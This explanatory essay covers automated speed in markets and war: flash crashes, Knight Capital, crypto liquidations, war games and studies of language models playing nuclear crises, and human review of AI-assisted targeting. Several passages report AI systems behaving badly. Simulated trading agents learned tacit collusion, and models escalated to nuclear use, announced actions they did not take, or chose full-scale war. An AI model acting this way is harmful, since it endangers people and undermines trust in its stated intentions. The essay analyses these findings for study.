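Neither group could hold many contracts. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 at once, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000, while the fund company wanted to sell 75,000. Other traders took up most of the difference between long-term sellers and long-term buyers, probably by buying E-minis and selling the matching shares in New York, which passed the pressure on to the share market. So the crash did not require a malfunction. Programs that traded smoothly on ordinary days could not absorb enough of an order this large, sold this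 quickly.

### The dispute over the cause

Press reports identified the seller as the fund company Waddell & Reed. The company replied that its sales were only about 1 per cent of the day's volume, which the market would normally absorb easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Its sales were a small share of the whole day's trading, but the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, nearly six times the largest combined holding of the fast firms and market makers. The company had earlier sold 75,000 contracts using both staff and programs that took account of price and time. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

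Euromoney's *Securities trading* found that some in the industry doubted the official account. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sold at the prices buyers were already offering, but only posted its own offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that only half of its orders worked this way. David Easley and colleagues detected unusually one-sided trading hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was already fragile. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large fake sell orders that day and on many others. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

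These explanations can all be partly true, because a large order does more harm in a market that is already short of buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues do not draw conclusions about causes from their statistics, since traders' holdings and prices affect each other. They do have strong evidence for a narrower claim: the fast firms did not start the crash, but their ordinary trading did not cushion it for long, and their selling coincided with some of the steepest falls.

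### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital severely disrupted trading, and other firms' programs did not contribute to the cause. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against the firm, describes what happened.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the eight computers that ran SMARS but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had not used since 2003. Knight had also reused the signal that once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code activated the old function on the eighth computer.

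Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. When the market opened, the eighth computer therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that those orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

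Staff had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not tell where the trades came from. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the cause while it kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven computers on which it worked, which activated Power Peg there too and made the problem worse.

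Knight spent most of those 45 minutes diagnosing the fault. It could have disconnected SMARS first and looked for the fault afterwards. That would have delayed customers' orders, but the fault was costing the firm an average of about $10 million a minute.

The SEC's market access rule already required brokers' systems to automatically block an order before it reached an exchange if it looked like an error or a duplicate, or if it would take the firm past a preset amount of capital. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion more of some stocks than it had sold, and sold $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought. If these positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about a second, and even a $150 million limit would have stopped the orders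 after about a minute.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule. The fine was small compared with the trading loss, which forced the firm to seek a rescue from investors. Knight merged with a competitor in July 2013.

### Who gained and who lost

In the crash of 6 May 2010, a firm that could cancel its orders within milliseconds could leave the market and return when prices settled. Many ordinary investors had stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell at whatever price is available once a share falls to a set level. These pre-authorised sales work badly when buyers have left. Suppose an investor has a $40 share and a stop-loss order set at $36. On a normal day the sale brings in almost $36. On 6 May it might have brought in $15, or even one cent, because some market makers met their duty to keep offering a price by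 bidding one cent.

The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40, but FOW notes that they let many others stand at badly depressed prices. An investor who sold a $40 share at $15 got it back, but one who sold at $17 lost $23 because that price was only 57.5 per cent below $40. Cancellation could also hurt traders who had helped to steady the market. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $35 had the purchase cancelled but not the resale, and then had to buy a share at $40 to deliver, losing $5 instead of gaining $20. Traders who fear this may not buy during the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

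Knight was one of the fast traders, so speed alone did not protect it. Its errors also moved prices for other traders, giving some better prices and others worse ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by over 10 per cent. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so most of those who had gained from Knight's mistake kept their profits.

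If every firm in a market speeds up by the same factor, the programs that withdraw can do so sooner, but a stop-loss order stays on the book as before. The gain favours whoever can cancel in time, though an investor may be able to do that in one crash and not in the next.

### Halts and price limits

A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when a set limit is crossed. In the United States, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Since 2013 each share has also had price bands. For most large companies, these block trades at prices more than 5 per cent above or below the average of the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Both rules apply on every American exchange at once,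 so sellers cannot switch to another.

In the model, a halt puts a long gap between two rounds. It can also lower the ratio, because if buyers return during the gap, the next sale moves the price less. The right length for a halt depends on why prices fell. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the two regulators concluded that the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news. A few seconds may be enough for other programs to start buying if the fall comes only from programs reacting to each other, but if a bank has failed, people need time to read the news and decide what its shares are worth.

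The best evidence for trading halts comes from March 2020, when fear of the pandemic drove the market down 7 per cent on four days, triggering a halt each time. Trading restarted in an orderly way after each one, and the market never reached the 13 per cent limit. But nobody can know what would have happened without the halts, and those falls had a real cause that took days to unfold.

The price bands themselves caused problems on 24 August 2015, when heavy selling at the opening led to nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Market makers keep the price of an index fund in line with the shares it holds, but they could not value or hedge a fund when trading in many of those shares had stopped. Several funds fell much further than their holdings. One that held equal amounts of the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost more than 40 per cent, while the index was down about 5 per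 cent.

Traders may also rush to sell before a halt. Suppose a trader can sell a share now for $95, or get caught in a halt and then sell for either $97 or $85, with an even chance of each. Waiting brings in $91 on average, so the trader sells at once and pushes the market closer to a halt. This is a milder form of the fear that can make a government strike first. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5 per cent and closure for the day after 7 per cent. On 7 January, prices fell from the first limit to the second within about two minutes of the restart, and China suspended the rule that night, after four days. The limits were too close together to leave much room for trading between them. American exchanges and brokers later reviewed the halts of March 2020 and found no significant rush of this kind.

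Pre-trade limits of the kind Knight lacked stop one firm's orders without trapping others in their positions. But they do little in a crash like the one in 2010, when each firm may be within its own limits.

### The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025

On 10 October 2025 an American threat of new tariffs on China set off a crash in the cryptocurrency market, which has no trading halts shared across exchanges. Prices fell sharply for about half an hour before partly recovering. A Financial Stability Institute paper, as reported by Proof of Talk, put forced liquidations at $19 billion and called this a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second.

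Much of the trading was in perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a cryptocurrency, have no expiry date and let traders bet far more than they deposit. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 to bet $10,000 that a price will rise. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange's software sells the position before then. This sale, called a liquidation, lowers the price for the next trader. If the price falls too fast for the software to sell in time, the loss exceeds the deposit and somebody else has to cover the difference.

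Exchanges then turn to auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders who had bet correctly on a fall. Binance, a large exchange, ranks traders by profit and leverage to decide whose positions to close first, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). On Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its trading records, auto-deleveraging closed $2.05 billion of positions that day, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes the episode as concentrated within five minutes. Hyperliquid had to cover $304.5 million in losses and took $704.6 million in gains from winning traders, more than twice as much, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026).

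This can create another loop. A market maker often uses one exchange to bet that prices will fall, which offsets the risk of cryptocurrency it holds elsewhere. If the exchange closes that winning bet while prices are still falling, the market maker loses its protection and may have to sell the cryptocurrency or stop trading. According to Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*, the exchange BitMEX blamed such a loop for damaging the firms that usually provide buy orders, and thought large market makers had lost more than ordinary traders. The law firm Seward & Kissel warned that stop-loss orders may also fail once market makers have left.

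The obvious remedy is to halt trading on every exchange at once. White, who writes a newsletter about the industry, notes that nothing paused the whole market while buyers regrouped, and that the price of one token, Cosmos, appeared to drop on Binance from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* contrasts crypto exchanges with older markets, which added circuit breakers after their own crashes. But no regulator has authority over all the crypto exchanges, and a halt on one would only send sellers to the others. No one could cancel trades across the market afterwards, either. Binance instead paid about $283 million in compensation to some of its customers.

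Hyperliquid's public records also allow a direct test of the runaway loop. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) measured how far each forced sale moved the price and how many further liquidations a move of that size triggered. Multiplying the two gives the ratio λ, which was only about 0.1 to 0.2. Under the formula V/(1 − λ), the loop therefore added 11 to 25 per cent to the initial selling. With λ that low, the rounds of forced selling die out almost at once, so faster trading could not have produced the explosive growth shown in the table's right-hand column.

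The crash was severe for other reasons. The first shock was large, it hit many traders who had borrowed heavily, and buyers withdrew, so each sale moved the price more than usual. Eighty-eight per cent of the forced selling after the crash began came within 30 minutes. Hyperliquid's backstop took over 63 per cent of the forced sales without putting them on the open market, which kept λ low when selling was heaviest. However, Garcia Seuma's figures cover only one exchange, so they cannot rule out a stronger loop between exchanges, such as the one BitMEX described.

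### Trading agents that learn

Conventional trading programs follow rules that people wrote. Newer ones learn their own strategies or act on written instructions, which makes it harder to predict how they will respond to each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested self-learning programs in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they learned to compete less aggressively and earned more than they would have under full competition.

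In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira had language models trade in a simulated market, with instructions to act as, for example, value investors or market makers. The models followed their instructions even when this lost money, and Lopez-Lira warned that models with similar instructions might react in the same way. That would affect the ratio between rounds. A small fall in price triggers only one or two of a hundred programs if each sells at a different price, but it can trigger all of them if they share a model and sell at nearly the same price.

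In April 2025, the Bank of England raised the further possibility that trading systems might learn that crashes are profitable and act to make them more likely. This is a concern about the future, and neither it nor the two simulations are evidence that learning agents have caused a real crash.

### Could there be a flash war?

The defence analyst Paul Scharre has used the term "flash war" for a conflict in which automated weapons react to each other as trading programs did in 2010. For example, one side's drones might move closer, prompting the other side's defences to jam them. If the drones treat the jamming as an attack and fire, the fighting could escalate before either government understands what is happening. If each response is larger than the last, faster systems would do more damage because they fit more rounds into the minutes that leaders need to intervene.

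But a conflict between two armies' automated systems would lack the features that ended the market crashes. No authority could halt both armies at once, as an exchange can halt trading. A falling price also attracts buyers, since a share worth $40 is a bargain at $20, whereas losses in battle may make a government more determined to retaliate.

Traders mostly accept a halt because the rules bind their rivals equally and they expect to go on trading afterwards. An army that is winning has reason to ignore a pause, and one that fears a second strike may use the pause to prepare a strike of its own. Military damage, such as a sunk ship, also cannot be undone, whereas an exchange can cancel a trade made at one cent, and Knight's rescuers could replace its lost capital.

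Pre-trade limits carry over better to weapons, because a state can limit its own weapons without anyone else's consent. It could, for example, allow a defence system to fire at incoming missiles but never at the base that launched them. Knight's limits would have cost it little on a normal day, but a state would take a greater risk, because an enemy that discovers a weapon's limits can plan an attack around them.

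## What war games and simulations show about fast automated decisions

Nobody has yet observed a flash war, so most of the evidence comes from war games, in which people or computer programs make decisions for states in an invented crisis. Games are good for finding possibilities that planners had missed. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led a study of machine-speed conflict at the American research organisation, cites Schelling's remark that people, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them.

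Games are much worse at measuring how often something happens. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that organisers usually play a game only a few times, with players whose backgrounds they cannot control for. A game also encourages players to act, because they have little to do while waiting and nobody dies if they misjudge, whereas a real government may spend most of a crisis waiting. One game in which fast machines bring about a war therefore shows only that this can happen. To show that speed was the cause, the organisers would have to replay the crisis slowly with the same forces and technology.

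### Two games with human players

Wong's game took place in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. According to an account published by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew, and China declared victory.

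RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves in the game suggest other causes too. The American side misread the blockade, and China may have attacked unmanned ships and aircraft more readily because nobody would die. Once people did die, Wong recalls, "it was a different game". All of this could have happened at a slower pace, and there was no slower game to compare it with.

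In the game, China left many decisions to machines but had crews on its vessels, while Japan and the United States kept decisions with people and sent machines to the front. RAND judged the allied arrangement less likely to escalate, but it left the initiative with China. That could be because human decisions add a fixed delay, or because the scenario made China the side trying to impose its will. Players also switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. A proper test of human control would have to assign the level of control instead of letting players choose it.

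In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran games that came closer to an experiment. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, were randomly divided into two groups. Both groups played a state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival and faced the same scripted moves over three rounds, ending in conventional strikes on satellites and early-warning radars. The only difference was that one group's intelligence briefing included how much AI the rival used.

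The groups did not differ significantly in their first response to the crisis or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the third round, the group that knew less responded with significantly more conventional force. With only 29 players, the lack of a significant difference on the first two measures is weak evidence that AI has no effect. If 6 of 15 players in one group and 9 of 15 in the other chose a military response, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly half the time.

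CSIS varied what players knew, but not how long they had to decide. Its script also ruled out a feedback loop, because the rival would make the same moves however quickly the players acted. Some players proposed attacking the rival's decision systems to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond.

AI does not always speed up decisions. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise in which experts faced a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with the help of a hypothetical AI adviser. The adviser gave the experts more to do, because they wanted to know how it worked and to compare its suggestions with those of people in the room. The RAND and CSIS games predate current AI models, and the players in all three exercises were responding to systems they had to imagine.

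### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can now have AI systems play through a simulated crisis hundreds of times. Rivera and colleagues did this in 2024 with five language models, and a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes the resulting escalation as hard to predict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both studies are evidence that some models tend to escalate, but neither set out to compare short decision times with long ones, so they are not evidence that speed causes the escalation.

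In the fullest recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, with the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon at 450, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

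Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the level of threats against cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident built into the simulation raised it to the maximum.

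The 95 per cent figure is the share of games with nuclear use, and each game offers many chances to use a weapon. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore 32 choices. If each choice carried an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 95 per cent of games would include it at least once. The rates for single decisions are much lower. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In crises that could escalate, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Most of these were threats. Even Gemini, which chose nuclear use more often than any other model, did so in only 1.9 per cent of answers. Either escalation builds up over a game, or Payne's scenarios pushed the models harder towards it.

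### What a deadline changed

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, which the models knew about. The other nine had only a general limit of 40 turns. Leaving out games in which a model played itself when counting wins, the results were these:

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
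| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Claude and Gemini behaved much the same with and without a deadline, but GPT-5.2 changed sharply. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost to Claude 3–0 without a deadline and won 3–0 with one. If every game were a coin toss, a reversal that complete would happen one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

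The deadline was the same for both sides and seems to have moved the advantage from one to the other, but it was counted in turns, so it did not shorten the time for thinking. The models went through the same steps of reasoning on turn 15 as on turn 1. The deadline instead removed the chance to recover later. Suppose a losing side has a 30 per cent chance of recovering if it is patient and a 20 per cent chance if it uses a nuclear weapon. With many turns left, it should wait. On the last turn, patience can no longer help, so it should strike, even if it has all day to think.

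GPT-5.2 reasoned this way on the last turn of one game, writing that it was behind and had "no future turn to recover". A president with seven minutes to decide is in nearly the opposite position, with very little time to think but a long time afterward to suffer the consequences.

The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one, the model read that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Under the rule for when striking first is advantageous, that is a reason to attack early however much time the model has to decide. In another, the model's government faced destruction, and the scenario included the advice that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power, where less was at stake. GPT-5.2 wrote during one game that the existential framing and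 the time pressure might both be distorting its judgement.

Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines from those of the scenarios' stories, but argues that each model behaved too consistently across scenarios for the stories to explain the change. This argument has some support, because GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. However, those rounds are not among the nine games without deadlines in the main comparison.

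The sides were also unequal in capability. Most games matched two different models, and one state had 1,944 nuclear warheads against the other's 347. Only three games matched a model against a copy of itself, and each model played such a game under only one of the two conditions.

### Prompts, rules and goals

Small changes in wording can alter a model's choices as much as Payne's deadlines did. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power in the last round of a game against a state that could not retaliate. Even when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every language and scenario. This fits the idea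 that a final turn, rather than haste, made GPT-5.2 aggressive in Payne's games, although the lack of risk could also explain its launches in Touchent's game.

Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. When the researchers asked the same question five times, reordering the answer options each time, all five replies agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A single run is therefore weak evidence about a model. Neither of these studies varied the time allowed for a decision.

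League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the goals in a game cause much of the escalation. They had AI players represent two nuclear states with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson do not claim to have found the cause, because they ran the game only a handful of times and let players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead attribute the escalation to models learning from writing about nuclear war that contains far more about coercion than about compromise.

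Payne's scoring may have added to the pressure. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Threats against cities also counted for much less until either side had used a tactical weapon. A model that could infer this rule from earlier turns therefore had a reason to cross the nuclear threshold, because doing so gave its threats their full effect.

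Payne anticipated the objection that Cold War briefings had primed the models, and replied that the same briefings produced very different behaviour. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war on turn 4 of one game, while Claude, in another, treated the intelligence as doubtful and began by pulling its forces back. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but the rules may still have pushed every model to escalate more than it otherwise would have. However, real governments have aims in a crisis, so a game without any is not a neutral baseline.

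Running the same game more often will not correct a bias in it. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the way players enter their moves. Those runs would help explain what causes escalation, but they would not measure the effect of speed.

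### A test that isolates decision time

To measure that effect, researchers could give both sides the same version of the same model, with equal forces and equal information, and let events unfold by the clock instead of in turns. They would then vary the pace and who needs human approval. At the fast pace, an attack and all the machines' work would take a tenth as long, but people would take as long as they needed. The fixed-delay model from the cyber cases predicts these results:

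| Who needs approval during the crisis | Effect of speeding up both sides' machines |
|---|---|
| Neither side | Little change |
| Defender only | More attacks succeed |
| Attacker only | Fewer attacks succeed |
| Both sides | Little change if both approvals take equally long |

An attacker can usually get approval before attacking, so many real crises resemble the second row. The last row could still produce more first strikes, because each side might fear being hit before its own approval arrives. If pace made a large difference when neither side needed approval, the cause would have to be something other than human delay, such as how the models react to fast events.

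Several precautions would avoid the problems in the earlier studies. Each game should end at a random moment, so that no player knows which move is the last. The scoring should not reward escalation for its own sake, and the goals should be the same in every condition. Half the warnings should be false, so that researchers can count mistaken strikes as well as missed attacks. In some games, researchers should tell the models that time is short when it is not, to separate the effect of the message from the effect of a real time limit.

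Human approval adds both a delay and a second judgement, and the test should separate these too. Some games could replace the person with a timer that waits as long as a person would and then always approves. If the results were the same, the human approver would be adding only delay.

The test would be large but feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in successful attacks from 40 to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 95 games in each condition. Two speeds and four approval arrangements make eight conditions and 760 games, of which 570 would need human participants. These participants would be the main expense. Because they would know that no real missiles were coming, the results would be better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in a real crisis.

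Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests models on text that keeps changing, and separates the time a model loses because its answer is out of date from the time it loses because its answer was wrong. Most of the GPT configurations tested lost more time to outdated answers than to wrong ones, and the ranking of the models changed with the interval between updates, which ranged from half a second to 8 seconds. The best model for advising in a crisis may therefore depend on how quickly the crisis unfolds.

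*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) reports similar trade-offs in a shooting game. A commercial AI agent that took more than five seconds per decision killed an average of 0.43 enemies per game, while a much smaller model averaged 1.93 when it planned 16 actions at a time. In another arrangement, the small model's only task was to pick a target about once a second, and simple rules aimed and fired. Every shot hit, which the paper attributes to the rules, not the model. The crisis test could usefully add a similar division of labour as a fifth arrangement, with actions authorised in advance instead of approved during the crisis.

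## What human reviewers catch when decisions come quickly

In 2026 American forces relied on AI in the war with Iran, and at least two serious errors got past the people who should have caught them. One obvious possible explanation is that the reviewers lacked time, which can happen in two ways.

### Volume and delay

Suppose an army's analysts must review 1,000 targets a day and each review takes 30 minutes. That is 500 hours of work a day, which requires about 21 analysts on duty around the clock, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. If only seven are on duty at a time, each target gets 10 minutes, but the army can allow more time by adding staff or striking fewer targets.

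Suppose a ship's radar shows a possible missile 60 seconds away, and a proper check takes 30 minutes. A thousand extra reviewers would hardly help. One could study the radar track while another calls air traffic control, but the check would still take as long as its slowest step. More reviewers can handle more decisions, but they can't make a single decision faster than that step allows.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have enough time. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and a 30-minute review catches 80 per cent of errors while a one-minute review catches 20 per cent. The 30-minute review misses 2 wrong targets and the one-minute review misses 8. But if the reviewers consult only the outdated database that produced the list, they miss all 10 at either speed.

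### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026 the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the military had prepared to act on it. According to Ynet's summary of the CNN story, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

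Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely. They learned how the analyst had produced it, and the military called off the operation. Nobody has said publicly what prompted the check. It may have been a routine step before any boarding, which would probably catch the next such error too, or one officer may have happened to doubt the report.

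*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that the Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment. All four sources described advanced preparations, but only one said that the intelligence report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

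There is also no public evidence that anyone was rushed. A merchant ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so the military may well have had hours or days to check the cargo, depending on how near the ship was to port.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, considers the episode a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss what it fails to flag. That seems a fair description of the analyst, but it may not fit the officers who received the report, because they may not have known that a chatbot was involved. They trusted a familiar type of document. Analysts used to have to spend time with the sources to produce one, and AI can now remove that work without changing how the document looks.

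### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning classes. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) by Crust News, an outlet hostile to the Trump administration. Other counts range from about 150 to 175, and accounts differ on whether two or three missiles struck.

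The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. The New York Times (2026) reported that satellite images showed a fence separating the two by 2016, and also showed three public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target when they reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Just Security wrote that officers there reportedly created the target coordinates without checking the label against current imagery.

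One American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to officials quoted in the American press. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised their account in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, using Palantir's Maven Smart System software to plan the strikes. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggested which unit should strike each target and with what weapons. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an army corps using Maven had matched a targeting cell of some 2,000 people in the 2003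 invasion of Iraq. If each target took 30 minutes to review, the first day's strikes on Iran would have required more than 20 people working at all times on review alone. There is no public information on how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

The main dispute is over how much AI was to blame. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and the article points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI.

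According to 凤凰网, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, while Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Both accounts could be true, in which case the staff were relying on a check that did not exist.

There were also too few people to do the checking. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Maven project, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely fill such posts in 2017. The Decoder reports that he still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan summary of Bloomberg's findings, also lists staffing cuts among the causes.

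The pace of the first day probably did not create the error, because the building had looked like a school for about ten years and the military could have corrected its records long before the war. But a thousand strikes in a day left less chance for somebody to notice the mistake. Even a list that is 99.9 per cent correct contains one wrong target in every 1,000, so a single disaster cannot show that reviewers using Maven make more mistakes than earlier reviewers did. Showing that would require error rates per strike for this war and earlier ones.

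The official findings may settle some of this, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing, according to *Хегсет* (2026) from the Russian state agency РИА Новости. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed its usual intelligence review of the strike. In September a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

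Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This check might catch a label that was ten years older than the latest imagery, but it would still miss the 2019 note if it searched only the main database. It could also produce too many flags. If the software flags 200 of 1,000 targets and each flag takes 30 minutes to resolve, the staff need another 100 hours. They will be tempted to dismiss the flags if most turn out to be harmless.

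### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system which they said used AI to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 people at its peak. After an internal check of several hundred names found it correct about 90 per cent of the time, the army allowed officers to adopt its lists. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

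The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or its records. But six officers gave a detailed account, and the army described what its rules required, which may differ from what officers did in the first weeks of the war.

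If the officers were right, few of the approvals had to be so quick. The same officer spoke of handling dozens of targets a day. Reviewing fifty targets takes about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each. At 10 minutes each, it takes a little over 8 hours, which one person can do in a shift. Some strikes were urgent because suspects could move, but there was no incoming missile that forced a decision within 20 seconds. Commanders wanted many targets quickly and accepted a brief check.

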